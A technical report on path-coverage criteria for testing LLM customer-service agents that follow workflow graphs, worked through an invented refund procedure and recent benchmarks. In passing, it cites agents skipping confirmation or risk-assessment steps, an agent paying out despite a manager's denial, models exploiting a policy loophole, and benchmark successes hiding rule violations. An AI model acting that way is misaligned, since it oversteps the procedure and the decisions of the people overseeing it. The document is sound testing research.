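# Path coverage as a testing criterion for LLM agents that follow a workflow graph

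## Workflow graphs, dialogue trajectories and test coverage

Path coverage measures how many of the possible routes through a procedure a set of tests has exercised. It comes from software testing, where engineers have since the 1960s measured how much of a program their tests run. It also applies to conversational agents that run on large language models (LLMs). A company that uses such an agent to handle refunds, bookings or fault reports usually wants it to follow a set procedure. If that procedure includes decisions, a tester can list the routes through it and check off each one tested.

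An agent of this kind is a language model inside a program that lets it take actions. The model reads the customer's message and either replies or calls a tool, which is a function such as "look up this order" or "issue this refund". The program runs the function and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next reply or tool call. Written instructions, usually called a policy or standard operating procedure, set out what the agent may do and in what order. The intent is what the customer wants, such as a refund or a change of address. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to do much more than write fluently. It must keep track of earlier turns, collect missing information, call the right tools, read their results correctly, and handle tool errors and requests outside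 its remit.

Developers mostly test these agents with a user simulator, a second language model that plays the customer. Before the dialogue starts, the tester sets up a fixture, meaning the accounts, orders and tool results that will steer the dialogue towards a chosen branch of the procedure. Afterwards an oracle decides whether the agent behaved correctly. The oracle may be a script that compares the database with its expected state, another language model that reads the dialogue, or a person. Much of the research on customer-service agents uses the τ-bench family of benchmarks, which works this way with simulated airline, retail and telecom customers.

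### From a written procedure to a graph

A workflow graph is a directed graph whose nodes are the steps of a procedure and whose edges are the permitted moves between them. For example, the instruction "if the customer bought the item more than 30 days ago, refuse; otherwise check the amount" becomes a node for checking the date, with one edge to refusing and another to checking the amount. Converting every instruction this way and joining the results produces the full graph. When a node has more than one outgoing edge, each of those edges is a branch. A path is a sequence of connected edges from the start of the graph to an end node.

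Workflow graphs differ in what their branch conditions depend on. In *SAGE*, a benchmark for service agents (Shi, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a move can depend on facts already in the company's systems or on judgments that the agent must make from the conversation, such as what type of order the customer means. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses logical expressions over tool results (a loan applicant's risk level equals "acceptable", for instance), so ordinary software can pick the next node without any judgment.

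Path coverage probably has most to offer for policies where the order of steps matters. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, analysed the three policies in τ²-bench and put the share of ordered workflow requirements at 54.0% for telecom, 4.7% for airline and 3.6% for retail. In telecom, the agent diagnoses a fault, gives an instruction and verifies the result. The airline and retail requirements are mostly flat prerequisites, such as "identify the customer before changing anything", which a simple checklist can represent about as well as a graph.

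Testers can obtain a workflow graph in several ways. In frameworks such as LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK, developers declare steps and transitions in code, and Xavier, M A and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, built a tool that extracts the graph directly from this code. If the procedure exists only as prose, a language model can extract the graph from the text. Kang and colleagues did this, then checked by hand that the graph covered the right requests and kept the prerequisites in order. A tester who can only chat with the agent can mine a graph from those conversations, as Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) did in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*.

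### The refund workflow

From here on, this report uses one small shop procedure as its example. The procedure and its traffic figures are invented.

A customer asks for a refund, and the agent looks up the order. If the lookup finds nothing, the agent asks for another order ID. The customer either supplies one, which leads back to the lookup, or gives up. Once the agent finds the order, it refuses the refund if the purchase was made outside a 30-day window. Otherwise, it checks the amount. Refunds up to $200 go directly to confirmation, while larger ones go first to a manager, who approves or denies them. At confirmation, the agent asks the customer whether to go ahead, and it issues the refund if the customer says yes or leaves the order unchanged if the customer says no.

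| Decision | Branch | Leads to | Assumed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | found | 30-day check | 90% |
| Order lookup | not found | retry question | 10% |
| Retry question | another ID | order lookup | 80% |
| Retry question | gives up | end: given up | 20% |
| 30-day check | inside the window | amount check | 80% |
| 30-day check | outside the window | end: refused | 20% |
| Amount check | up to $200 | confirmation | 95% |
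| Amount check | over $200 | manager | 5% |
| Manager | approved | confirmation | 90% |
| Manager | denied | end: refused | 10% |
| Confirmation | yes | end: refunded | 90% |
| Confirmation | no | end: order kept | 10% |

Each share is a percentage of the dialogues that reach that decision. It stays the same on every visit, so a second lookup also fails 10% of the time. The graph has 11 nodes: the start, the six decisions and four ends (both kinds of refusal lead to the same end). Its 13 edges are the 12 branches in the table and the edge from the start to the lookup.

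The retry question in this graph leads back to the lookup, creating a loop. The graph therefore has no longest path, because a customer could give wrong IDs any number of times. Balaji and colleagues avoid this by admitting only graphs without loops. Order data determine the results of the lookup, the 30-day check and the amount check, while a manager makes the fourth decision and the customer's replies determine which branch follows the retry question and the confirmation. To test a particular branch, a tester therefore has to set up the data in some cases and the simulated customer's behaviour in others.

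### The path and the trajectory

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on order 4417. The agent calls the lookup tool, which shows that the order was for a $60 kettle bought 12 days ago. The agent tells her that the order qualifies and asks whether to go ahead. She says yes, and the agent calls the refund tool and tells her that the money is on its way.

A trajectory is the ordered record of a conversation's user messages, agent messages, tool calls and tool results. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses the word in nearly the same sense and distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world at the end. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

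The kettle dialogue follows the path from the start through lookup, 30-day check, amount check and confirmation to "refunded". This path has five edges, four of them branches, but the agent sent the customer only two messages. One agent turn crossed several nodes, and the date and amount checks produced no messages of their own. The same step can also be worded differently in different dialogues. Lin and colleagues, who had to recover steps from chat text alone, count a request for a "reservation code" and a request for a "booking reference" as the same activity.

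If the agent instead looks up the kettle, sees that it qualifies and issues the refund without asking the customer, the specified path (the one the graph prescribes for this order and this customer) stays the same. The trajectory no longer follows that path, because the graph has no edge from the amount check to "refunded". The database still ends up in the correct state, since the customer would have said yes.

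Researchers have compared the two in different ways, and the choice decides whether they would notice this fault. In SAGE a rule engine computes the correct path $p^*$ from the system data and from labels that judge models assign to the conversation, and compares it with the path $p$ that the agent itself reports:

$$\text{path score} = \frac{|p \cap p^*|}{|p^*|}$$

If the formula covers the whole kettle dialogue and the agent accurately reports the nodes it visited, an agent that skips the confirmation matches five of the six reference nodes and scores 0.83. Unnecessary extra steps don't lower the score, because the denominator counts only the nodes on the reference path. Balaji and colleagues use a stricter test. They compare the expected sequence of tool calls with the actual one and give the conversation zero if a call is missing, extra or out of order. But this comparison alone would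 pass both versions of the kettle dialogue, because each contains one lookup and one refund, and asking for confirmation is not a tool call.

Leaving the specified path is not always a fault, either. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test in τ²-bench by finding a policy loophole that gave the customer a better result than the expected one, though the airline might object to that result. The path is a standard that somebody wrote down, so the oracle has to judge whether a departure from it is a fault.

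Customers leave the path too. If the kettle's owner answers the confirmation question with "could I have store credit instead?", her message is an off-procedure input, which means it matches no outgoing edge of the current node. Conversely, an infeasible path is one that the graph permits but that no real combination of data and user behaviour can produce. If the shop sold nothing above $200, for example, every path through the manager would be infeasible.

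Two runs of the same test can produce different trajectories because a language model's output varies. A fixture meant to reach a branch doesn't guarantee that the dialogue gets there, so a tester has to measure coverage from the trajectories the agent produced.

### Task success and coverage

Agents are usually scored by task success, the share of test dialogues that end well. Often "well" means that the final database state is right, perhaps along with a few statements to the customer. By that standard, the kettle refund without confirmation counts as a success. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined the successes that τ-bench had credited to GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 and found that between 27% and 78% of them contained some violation. The violations include false statements about policy or data as well as broken procedure, and a language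 model did the grading, so these percentages are not a direct count of skipped steps.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) gives an example of such a violation. An airline customer with seven reservations asked an agent to find and cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two and earned full reward, but it sent the customer text in the same message as a tool call, which the airline's policy forbids. It also never fetched the reservations again to check that the cancellations had gone through. This second complaint is weaker, because the re-check came from a plan that a language model had predicted for the task. Balaji and colleagues illustrate a more worrying violation, in which a loan agent skips the risk assessment, approves the loan and leaves the applicant satisfied.

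A stricter oracle would catch much of this. In tests by Laskar and colleagues, GPT-5.4 passed a simple rule-based check 90.6% of the time. The check mainly covered whether the model had called the required tools and ended the conversation. When five judge models assessed the whole dialogue, the average pass rate fell to 45.0%. But even a strict oracle cannot grade a branch that no test dialogue reached.

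A coverage criterion addresses that gap by listing what a test suite must exercise, for example every branch of the graph. Each item on the list is an obligation, and evidence in a trajectory that the test exercised it is a witness. Coverage is the share of obligations with at least one witness in the suite. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) applies this scheme to systems of several cooperating agents and requires positive evidence. If an agent must not use some tool, for example, the absence of a call does not show that any test challenged the ban. Likewise, in the refund workflow, a trajectory must contain the manager's denial to be a witness for it; the absence of a refund is not enough.

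Task success is a fraction of the number of tests, while coverage is a fraction of the number of obligations. A hundred dialogues like the first kettle refund, all handled perfectly, give a task success of 100% but a branch coverage of only 4 out of 12, and adding another one would change neither score. Such a suite is somewhat plausible, since under the assumed rates about 62% of all refund dialogues follow exactly this path.

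Xavier and colleagues give an example of a fault that can exist in the unvisited part of the graph. A developer adds a drafting step to the normal-priority route of an email agent but forgets to connect it to the sending step. The agent still sends urgent mail, but ordinary mail silently stops at the draft. A test suite containing only urgent messages would never reveal the fault.

Published benchmarks have similar gaps. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) asked two judge models which rules of the airline policy are challenged by the 50 airline tasks in τ³-bench, meaning that the customer wants something the rule forbids. Only 31% of the rules were challenged in at least three tasks by one judge's count, and 46% by the other's. An agent could therefore handle many of the rules badly and lose few points. Some of the remaining rules may have been challenged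 in one or two tasks, so the figures do not show that over half the policy went untested. The result also depends on what is counted. Koren and colleagues counted challenges because nearly every task touches most of the rules in some way, so counting every relevant rule would show nearly complete coverage for almost any benchmark.

Very high success scores leave room for faults of this kind. On Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom* leaderboard the best models score about 99%. Suppose a refund agent did that well under traffic sampling, which means drawing test dialogues with the frequencies found among real users. Allowing for retries, about 97.8% of refund dialogues eventually find an order, so the share in which a manager denies the refund is

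$$0.978 \times 0.80 \times 0.05 \times 0.10 \approx 0.0039,$$

or roughly one dialogue in 250. An agent that ignored every denial and paid out regardless, but made no other mistake, would have a task success of 99.6%. In a suite of 100 sampled dialogues it would more likely than not score a clean 100%, because about two such suites in three contain no denial at all.

Targeting tests at uncovered items helps, but does not by itself achieve full coverage. Kahani and Bagherzadeh generated dialogues to reach each coverage obligation in ten multi-agent workflows, with a limited number of retries. These dialogues exercised 54 of the 75 permitted tool uses and 36 of the 48 handovers between agents.

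## Coverage criteria, from single steps to whole paths

A coverage criterion defines what a tester counts, which can be the steps of a workflow, its branches, short runs of branches or complete paths. Testing longer sequences catches faults that depend on a combination of steps, but a workflow has more of these sequences, sometimes far too many to test.

### Nodes, branches and edge pairs

Node coverage, the weakest criterion in common use, requires the test dialogues to visit every node at least once between them. Four dialogues can do this on the refund workflow, one for each way it can end. One customer gives up after a failed lookup, and another tries to return an order too late. A third gets a $350 refund after a manager approves it, and a fourth changes her mind about a $60 refund at the confirmation question. These dialogues visit all 11 nodes but miss two of the 12 branches, because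 no customer supplies a second order ID and no manager denies a request.

Branch coverage requires the test dialogues to take every branch. This takes at least five dialogues here, because five edges lead into the graph's end nodes and each dialogue can use only one of them. Branch coverage also guarantees node coverage, since a dialogue can reach a node only by following an edge into it. Testers call this relation subsumption. One criterion subsumes another if satisfying the first always means satisfying the second (Kvalsvik, 2025, *Prime Path Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection*).

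Edge-pair coverage requires tests to cover every pair of edges that can be taken one after the other. The refund workflow has 16 such pairs, such as "the manager approves, then the customer says no", and seven dialogues can cover them all. All-paths coverage, the strictest criterion, requires tests to cover every complete route from the start to an end.

The distance between these criteria grows quickly with the size of the workflow. Imagine an onboarding procedure with ten yes/no questions, where each answer has its own follow-up step and both follow-ups lead to the next question. It has 20 branches, and two dialogues cover them: one customer answers yes throughout, the other no. Four dialogues are enough for all edge pairs, because only the combinations of neighbouring answers matter. But the number of complete paths is

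$$2^{10} = 1{,}024.$$

An eleventh question would double this to 2,048, while two dialogues would still cover every branch.

### A fault that branch coverage can miss

Suppose a customer mistypes her order ID, corrects it so that the agent finds the order, and asks for a $350 refund. The agent sends the request to a manager. After the manager approves it, the agent makes the refund call with the first order ID in the conversation, which is the mistyped one. This error occurs only when a retry comes before a manager's approval. If there is no retry, the conversation contains only one ID, and when no approval is needed, the agent issues the refund soon after the correction and uses the right ID.

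These five dialogues cover all 12 branches and never trigger the fault:

- The lookup fails and the customer gives up.
- The lookup fails, the customer supplies another ID, and the agent refuses because the purchase is too old.
- A manager denies a $350 refund.
- A manager approves a $350 refund and the customer says yes.
- The customer asks for a $60 refund, then says no.

The suite contains a retry and an approval, but in separate dialogues. Edge-pair coverage doesn't require a dialogue with both, because the date and amount checks lie between them. Traffic sampling would probably take a while to find the fault, because under the assumed shares about one refund dialogue in 400 combines a retry, an approval and a final yes.

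Ordinary programs have the same problem. Kvalsvik reproduces a small function by the computer scientist John Regehr that takes a number, clears a pointer if the number is above 10, and reads through that pointer if the number is below 20. Tests with 5 and 25 take both branches of both conditions and pass, but any whole number from 11 to 19 makes the function read through the cleared pointer. The function also shows why full path coverage may be unattainable. The path that skips both the clearing and the reading is infeasible, because no number is both at most 10 and at least 20.

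Combinations of steps may be a bigger concern in an LLM agent than in a program. A program carries forward only the values its code stores, whereas the model usually receives the conversation as input at every step. It can therefore mistakenly use a wrong order ID from ten messages ago, even if nobody designed the retry question to affect the refund call.

### Basis paths

Basis-path coverage is an old compromise between branches and all paths. It rests on cyclomatic complexity, a measure that Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976. For a connected graph with $E$ edges, $N$ nodes, one start and one end, it is

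$$M = E - N + 2.$$

The refund workflow has four ends, so a tester first joins them to a single exit, which adds four edges and one node. The complexity is then $17 - 12 + 2 = 7$. When every decision is two-way, the complexity is the number of decisions plus one, so the ten-question procedure has a complexity of 11.

This number is the size of a basis, a largest possible set of linearly independent paths. To check independence, a tester counts how often each path uses each edge. The paths are independent if no path's counts can be produced by adding and subtracting multiples of the others' counts. A basis covers every branch, because paths that all skip a branch can't be combined to produce a path that uses it.

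Unfortunately, a basis can still miss the order-ID fault. Take three dialogues from a possible basis: in $A$ the customer corrects her ID and the agent refuses an old order, in $B$ a manager approves a $350 refund without any retry and the customer says yes, and in $C$ the agent finds an old order at once and refuses. Edge by edge,

$$A + B - C = \text{retry, manager approval and refund}.$$

The right-hand side is the path on which the agent fails. Because it is a linear combination of $A$, $B$ and $C$, a tester who has run those three doesn't need to include it in the basis. But the agent's behaviour on those three paths doesn't determine its behaviour on this one.

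Neither basis-path coverage nor edge-pair coverage guarantees the other. Four dialogues can cover every edge pair in the ten-question procedure, but a basis has 11 paths. A basis for the refund workflow may omit the edge pair in which a manager approves and the customer then declines.

### Loops, bounds and prime paths

The refund workflow also has a retry loop. Each number of wrong IDs creates a different path, so there are infinitely many paths to cover and no finite test suite can achieve all-paths coverage.

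The simplest repair is to bound the number of new order IDs allowed after the first. If the tester allows none, the refund workflow has seven paths. Allowing one gives 14, and each further attempt adds seven. Even a bound of one forces a dialogue through the order-ID fault. The choice of bound is somewhat arbitrary, though, and a bound of three will miss a fault that begins with the fourth wrong ID.

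Prime paths avoid the need to choose a number. Offutt (2025) describes in lecture slides how the rules for testing loops changed. In the 1980s, a formal rule to execute each loop exactly once replaced an informal approach. In the 1990s, testers informally aimed to skip each loop, run it once and run it more than once. Offutt and Paul Ammann then devised prime path coverage because they were frustrated with the older ways of handling loops.

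The word "path" has a looser meaning here, because a prime path may begin or end in the middle of the graph. A stretch of the graph is simple if it visits no node twice, except that it may return to its first node and stop there. A simple stretch is prime if it isn't part of a longer simple stretch. A finite graph has finitely many simple stretches, so it also has finitely many prime paths.

The refund workflow has 15 prime paths. Seven run from the start to an end without repeating a node. Six begin at the retry question and continue through the lookup to an end. One of these six goes through the lookup, both checks, the manager's approval and the confirmation to "refunded", so a dialogue that covers it must pass through the order-ID fault. The last two paths are the loop itself, one starting from the lookup and the other from the retry question. To cover the one that starts from the retry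 question, a dialogue must reach that question twice, so the customer has to supply a second ID that also fails.

| Criterion | Obligations in the refund workflow | Fewest refund dialogues | Fewest dialogues for ten yes/no questions | Forces retry, approval and refund together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node | 11 | 4 | 2 | no |
| Branch | 12 | 5 | 2 | no |
| Edge-pair | 16 | 7 | 4 | no |
| Basis-path | 7 | 7 | 11 | no |
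| Prime-path | 15 | 13 | 1,024 | yes |
| All paths, at most one new ID | 14 | 14 | 1,024 | yes |
| All paths | infinite | none suffices | 1,024 | yes |

The subsumption diagram by Ammann and Offutt, in *Overview Graph Coverage Criteria*, orders the main criteria from strongest to weakest: complete paths, prime paths, edge pairs, edges and nodes. Satisfying one criterion also satisfies those after it, but not those before it. Basis paths belong on a side branch above edges. *Overview of Test Coverage Criteria for Test Case Generation* (2022) shows that covering every edge pair doesn't guarantee covering every prime path, using a graph with three successive two-way choices and eight paths. A tester can drop one of the eight and still cover every edge pair, because the remaining paths contain both of its pairs.

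Kvalsvik notes that prime paths only "almost" subsume edge pairs, because they can miss pairs that involve a node with an edge to itself. The refund workflow as drawn has no such edge, but if its lookup had one, edge-pair coverage would require the sequence start, lookup, lookup. No prime path contains that sequence, because it repeats a node without being a loop.

The list of prime paths is finite, but a suite that covers all of them could still miss a fault that appears only after repeated loops. For example, if the agent confused IDs only after two retries followed by an approval, a dialogue with one retry would already cover the relevant prime path. Prime path coverage also doesn't reduce the number of paths created by successive decisions. In the ten-question procedure no path repeats a node, so every complete path is prime and all 1,024 remain. *Efficient Prime Paths Generation* (Ruszil,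 Roman and Polański, 2026) gives the general count for such graphs as $2^{(n-1)/3}$, where $n$ is the number of nodes. Here $n$ is 31, counting the ten questions, their follow-up steps and a common end. Ruszil and colleagues designed their algorithm to output prime paths one at a time because there can be so many. The GNU compiler stops its prime path analysis by default once it has counted 250,000 candidates.

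Kvalsvik cites two experimental comparisons in which prime path coverage found more defects in programs than edge-pair coverage, although its balance of cost and benefit was rated worse in one of them. These results apply only loosely to agents, because an agent dialogue costs much more to run than a unit test and may go differently when repeated. For a workflow as small as the refund example, running 13 dialogues instead of five seems like little extra work to catch interactions. For a workflow with ten independent questions, most testers would probably settle for edge pairs and add the combinations that worry them.

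### Intent coverage in older chatbots

Agent developers have not agreed on any of these criteria. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) find no widely accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough. Practitioners pick edge cases, sample trajectories, cluster user queries or set an acceptable failure rate, and they decide for each project how much testing is enough.

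Coverage was easier to measure for an earlier kind of chatbot, built on platforms such as Google's Dialogflow and the open-source Rasa. On these platforms, a developer declares the intents the chatbot should recognise, the entities (types of value, such as a date or a currency) and the flows that connect the intents. An intent can be as small as a greeting. A trained classifier assigns each user message to an intent. If it finds no match, the chatbot falls back on a special intent that typically asks the user to rephrase.

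In *Coverage-based Strategies for the Automated Synthesis of Test Scenarios for Conversational Agents*, Cañizares, Ávila and colleagues (2024) proposed coverage criteria for chatbots designed with declared intents and flows. They also proposed strategies for generating tests to meet these criteria, some of which keep the test suite small. In experiments on open-source Dialogflow and Rasa chatbots, they reported higher coverage, more correct tests and less testing time than with an existing tool. For LLM agents, this work is now mainly of historical interest because they often have no declared intents or flows to cover.

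In *Test Case Generation for Dialogflow Task-Based Chatbots* (2025), Rapisarda, Clerissi and colleagues measured the coverage three test generators achieved on seven small chatbots with 35 intents in total. They also planted 97 defects, one at a time, and counted how many each test suite detected.

| Generator | Tests generated | Intents covered | Entity values covered | Planted defects detected |
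|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botium | 525 | 74% | 26% | 47% |
| Charm | 106 | 51% | 26% | 45% |
| CTG | 546 | 74% | 47% | 57% |

All three generators often missed the fallback intent because they built their tests from the chatbot's own training phrases, which are examples of successful use. They also had trouble with intents that make sense only after an earlier exchange. For instance, Botium started one conversation with a currency converter by sending "now into Euros" without first giving an amount.

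Larger test suites did not always cover more intents. On the currency converter, Botium and CTG generated 39 tests each and Charm generated 17, but all three covered 66% of intents. Botium and CTG also covered the same share of intents overall, yet CTG detected nine more planted defects. Rapisarda and colleagues attribute this to CTG using a wider range of entity values and recording the chatbot's real replies as the expected ones.

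Intent coverage, like node coverage, counts the places a test suite has visited and ignores how it got there. In *Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots*, Clerissi and Micucci (2026) have registered a larger study that will also measure the flows covered. They plan to run five test generators, including the tool by Cañizares and colleagues, on 45 chatbots.

### Counting the paths an agent takes

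A tester can still count the different things an agent does without a declared design. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for detecting when a change has made an agent worse, measures coverage this way. It uses five numbers, for tools, decision paths, states, extreme parameter values and language models, and combines them with a geometric mean, so a zero in any of them makes the total zero.

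A decision path in AgentAssay is the sequence of actions in a trajectory, each paired with the tool that the agent used, if any. An action can be a step of reasoning, a tool call or a response. Decision-path coverage is

$$C_{\text{path}} = \frac{\text{distinct decision paths observed}}{\text{estimated number of feasible decision paths}}.$$

The denominator is the hard part, since nobody has a list of everything an open-ended agent might do. If the agent runs on an explicit graph, Bhardwaj suggests enumerating its paths up to a maximum depth. Otherwise, AgentAssay borrows the Chao1 estimator from ecology, where it serves to estimate how many species live in an area from a limited sample of animals. If testers have observed $d$ distinct paths, of which $f_1$ appeared exactly once and $f_2$ exactly twice, the estimated total is

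$$\hat{N} = d + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

The idea is that a sample full of species seen only once probably missed many others, whereas a sample in which nearly everything has turned up repeatedly probably missed few. Suppose a test suite produces 40 distinct paths, 12 of them once and 6 of them twice. The estimate is

$$40 + \frac{12^2}{2 \times 6} = 52,$$

which means about 12 unseen paths and a coverage of $40/52$, or 77%.

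Unlike coverage of a fixed list, this measure can fall when a dialogue follows a new path and rise when one repeats a known path. If the next dialogue follows a path that nobody has seen before, the suite has 41 distinct paths, 13 of them seen once. The estimated total rises to about 55 and coverage falls to 74%. If the next dialogue instead repeats a path seen once, coverage rises to 82%. Bhardwaj acknowledges that coverage can fall temporarily in this way and proves that it approaches 100% in the long run. The formula also works only if at least one path has been seen exactly twice, because otherwise it divides by zero.

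A more serious limitation is that Chao1 estimates only what further sampling from the same source would find. If every order in a refund suite costs less than $200, no dialogue will reach the manager. Yet after enough dialogues, the agent's usual variations will all have appeared several times, and the Chao1 estimate will be that almost nothing remains unseen. In ecology too, Chao1 is best read as a lower bound on the number of species, so a coverage figure based on it is more likely to be too high than too low.

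Counting observed action sequences also gives credit for incorrect ones. Suppose the agent usually looks up the kettle, asks for confirmation and issues the refund, but in one dialogue issues the refund without asking. That dialogue has a different sequence of actions, so it adds a new decision path to the numerator. An agent that kept breaking the procedure in new ways would keep raising its coverage. AgentAssay evaluates correctness separately, but its path measure doesn't use the result.

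The sequences can also split or merge the paths of the workflow. If the trajectory records reasoning as separate steps, an agent that reasons once more before the same tool call creates a new decision path, although the customer notices nothing. Paths can merge when, for example, one customer declines a $60 refund at the confirmation question and another gives up after a failed lookup. In both dialogues the agent makes one lookup, asks a question and sends a closing message. Leaving reasoning steps aside, AgentAssay counts one decision path where the refund workflow has two.

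If a workflow graph exists, a tester can avoid these problems by matching each trajectory against it. Only paths that the graph permits should count as covered, and the tester can record any others as departures for the oracle to judge. Decision-path coverage is still useful for measuring how varied an agent's behaviour is. For example, a sudden jump in the number of distinct sequences after an update is worth investigating.

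Chance also complicates all of these measures. One dialogue is enough to cover a path, but it is only one sample of how the agent behaves there. Bhardwaj calculates that a test needs roughly 100 runs per scenario to detect a ten-point drop in the success rate with conventional error levels. Running that many for each of the 1,024 paths through the ten questions would take more than 100,000 dialogues.

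### Workflow coverage and code coverage

The program around the model, called the harness, is ordinary software, so developers can measure its code coverage with standard tools. That figure can differ widely from workflow coverage, so it is not a reliable substitute.

If the refund policy is written entirely in the agent's prompt, the harness has no code for the 30-day window. It only has a loop that calls the model, runs any tool call the model outputs and sends any reply to the customer. The kettle dialogue could exercise most of that loop while covering only 4 of the 12 workflow branches. But a suite that covered all 12 might never test how the harness handles a tool call with a missing field. Kahani and Bagherzadeh count the tools and handovers between agents that a suite covers, a measure somewhere between harness code coverage and workflow branch coverage. They warn that even full coverage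 of that structure does not guarantee correct behaviour.

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, examined the harness code of ten popular open-source agent systems, including the coding agents OpenHands and Aider and the general-purpose agent OpenClaw. They traced which parts of the code depend on the model's output, directly or through other code. These parts made up 22% of the lines on average but 32% of the branches, since much of the code's decision-making is a reaction to the model's output.

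The developers' own tests covered an average of 41.18% of the branches in this model-dependent code, ranging from 7% for RD-Agent to 83% for Kimi Code. Average branch coverage for the complete projects was lower, at 37%. Xiong and colleagues also planted small faults in the model-dependent code, and the existing tests detected an average of 33.60% of them. The tests missed some faults because they never ran the affected code, and others because they ran it but checked too little to detect the change.

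The study sampled 700 conditions from this code and sorted them by purpose to find which kinds of decisions were tested least. The worst-covered group was orchestration, the code that controls what the agent does next. Tests had exercised every outcome of only 14 of its 98 conditions (14.29%) and had never reached 62 of them. Among conditions that handle tool calls, 38% were fully covered. A tool call has a fixed format that a tester can easily vary, but an orchestration decision may depend on everything that has happened so far in the session.

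Orchestration conditions are the closest counterpart in this study to the decisions in a workflow graph, and the two partly overlap when a developer has written the workflow in code. But 14.29% is not an estimate of how much of their workflows these systems test, because most of the ten systems write software or do research without a fixed procedure comparable to a refund policy. Their tests also make heavy use of mocks, prepared responses that stand in for the model. A test with a mock can check that the harness sends a $350 refund to the manager once the model asks for approval, but not whether the model would ask.

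Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for uncovered model-dependent code. It adds to existing generators mainly by helping to construct realistic situations, such as a tool result that matches an earlier call and has all the fields the code expects. In two hours per project, it raised branch coverage of the model-dependent code by an average of 25.41 percentage points. The share of sampled orchestration conditions that were fully covered rose from 14% to 42%.

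The additional tests also found bugs. HarnessTester detected 43 of 250 historical bugs from the ten systems when given the functions to test, while the established generators chosen for comparison detected 2. A version without the help in constructing realistic situations detected 15, so much of the gain came from reaching the code in a valid state. Even with the functions specified, HarnessTester missed more than four-fifths of the bugs. In current releases, it found 122 bugs, 88 of them new. Developers had confirmed 69 of the new bugs by the time of writing.

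One of the new bugs was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. Browser Use removes passwords and other secrets before saving a record of its actions, but it did not remove secrets in nested lists. The agent could complete its task by the correct path and still leave a readable credential in the saved file.

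## Enumerating valid trajectories and choosing a small covering set

To test paths, a tester has to list them, remove the impossible ones, and choose which of the rest to run, because there are usually too many to run them all. A tester can do this by hand for a graph the size of the refund workflow, but a short program is more reliable and also works on larger graphs.

### Listing the paths

The usual method is depth-first search. The program follows one branch after another until it reaches an end node, then backs up to the most recent decision that still has an untried branch. If $k$ is the largest number of retries the tester allows, the search on the refund workflow goes like this:

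1. Begin a path at the start node.
2. If the path has reached an end node, save a copy and go to step 4.
3. Otherwise, follow the first untried edge out of the current node and return to step 2. Skip "another ID" if the path already contains it $k$ times.
4. Back up along the path to the last node with an edge that the search can still try, and continue from step 3. If there is no such node, stop.

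With no retries allowed and the branches ordered as in the first section's table, the program first saves the path "found, inside the window, up to $200, yes". It backs up to the confirmation, takes "no" and saves a second path. Then it backs up to the amount check and follows the other branch to the manager, which gives three more paths. The sixth path is the refusal of an old order, and in the seventh the customer gives up after a failed lookup.

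Without the bound, a program that tried "not found" and "another ID" first would repeat the retry loop forever and never save a path. Balaji and colleagues use breadth-first search to list the paths in their benchmark, JourneyBench, whose graphs have no loops. This search extends every partial path by one step before extending any of them further, so it finds the same paths as depth-first search, but shortest first. It keeps all the unfinished paths in memory, whereas depth-first search keeps only the current one.

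Some mistakes in a graph are easy to catch before the search begins. *AgentSkiller* (2026), a pipeline that synthesises tasks for agents, has a language model draw the graph and then runs a fixed program to check it. The graph must have no loops and exactly one node without incoming edges, and every other node must be reachable from that node. If a check fails, the model tries again with feedback.

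The refund workflow would fail the last check. A tester can avoid this failure by unrolling the loop, which means drawing a separate copy of the lookup and the retry question for each permitted attempt. The last copy of the retry question then leads only to "gives up".

### Counting without listing

A tester may want to know how many paths there are before asking a program to list them. This takes one pass through the graph, starting from the end nodes. Each end node counts as one completion, meaning one way for the dialogue to finish from there. For every other node, the tester adds up the completions of the nodes its edges lead to:

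$$P(v) = \sum_{v \to w} P(w).$$

If the customer may not retry, the retry question has one completion, "gives up". The others follow in order:

| Node | Sum | Completions |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Manager | 2 + 1 | 3 |
| Amount check | 2 + 3 | 5 |
| 30-day check | 5 + 1 | 6 |
| Order lookup | 6 + 1 | 7 |

The start has a single edge to the lookup, so the workflow has 7 paths without a retry. With retries, the count at the lookup depends on how many the customer has left. If $L_k$ is the count with $k$ left, the customer can either have the order found, which gives 6 completions, or land at the retry question. There she gives up or goes back to the lookup with one retry fewer:

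$$L_k = 6 + 1 + L_{k-1}, \qquad L_0 = 7, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L_k = 7(k+1).$$

Allowing three retries therefore gives 28 paths.

The time needed to count the paths grows only with the number of edges, however many paths there are. A computer can calculate almost instantly that 50 successive yes/no questions produce about $10^{15}$ paths, so the tester knows to aim for a weaker criterion than covering every path.

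The number of paths through a node is the number of ways to reach it multiplied by the number of ways to finish from it. An agent can reach the confirmation in two ways, directly or after a manager's approval, and can finish in two ways from there, so 4 of the 7 paths pass through it. A program can also use these counts to pick paths at random without listing them all.

A count of zero means that no path leads from that node to a declared end. Xavier and colleagues describe an example in which a developer forgot to connect the drafting step to the sending step. AgentSkiller's three checks would miss that fault, because the drafting step can still be reached from the start.

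### Paths that no customer can take

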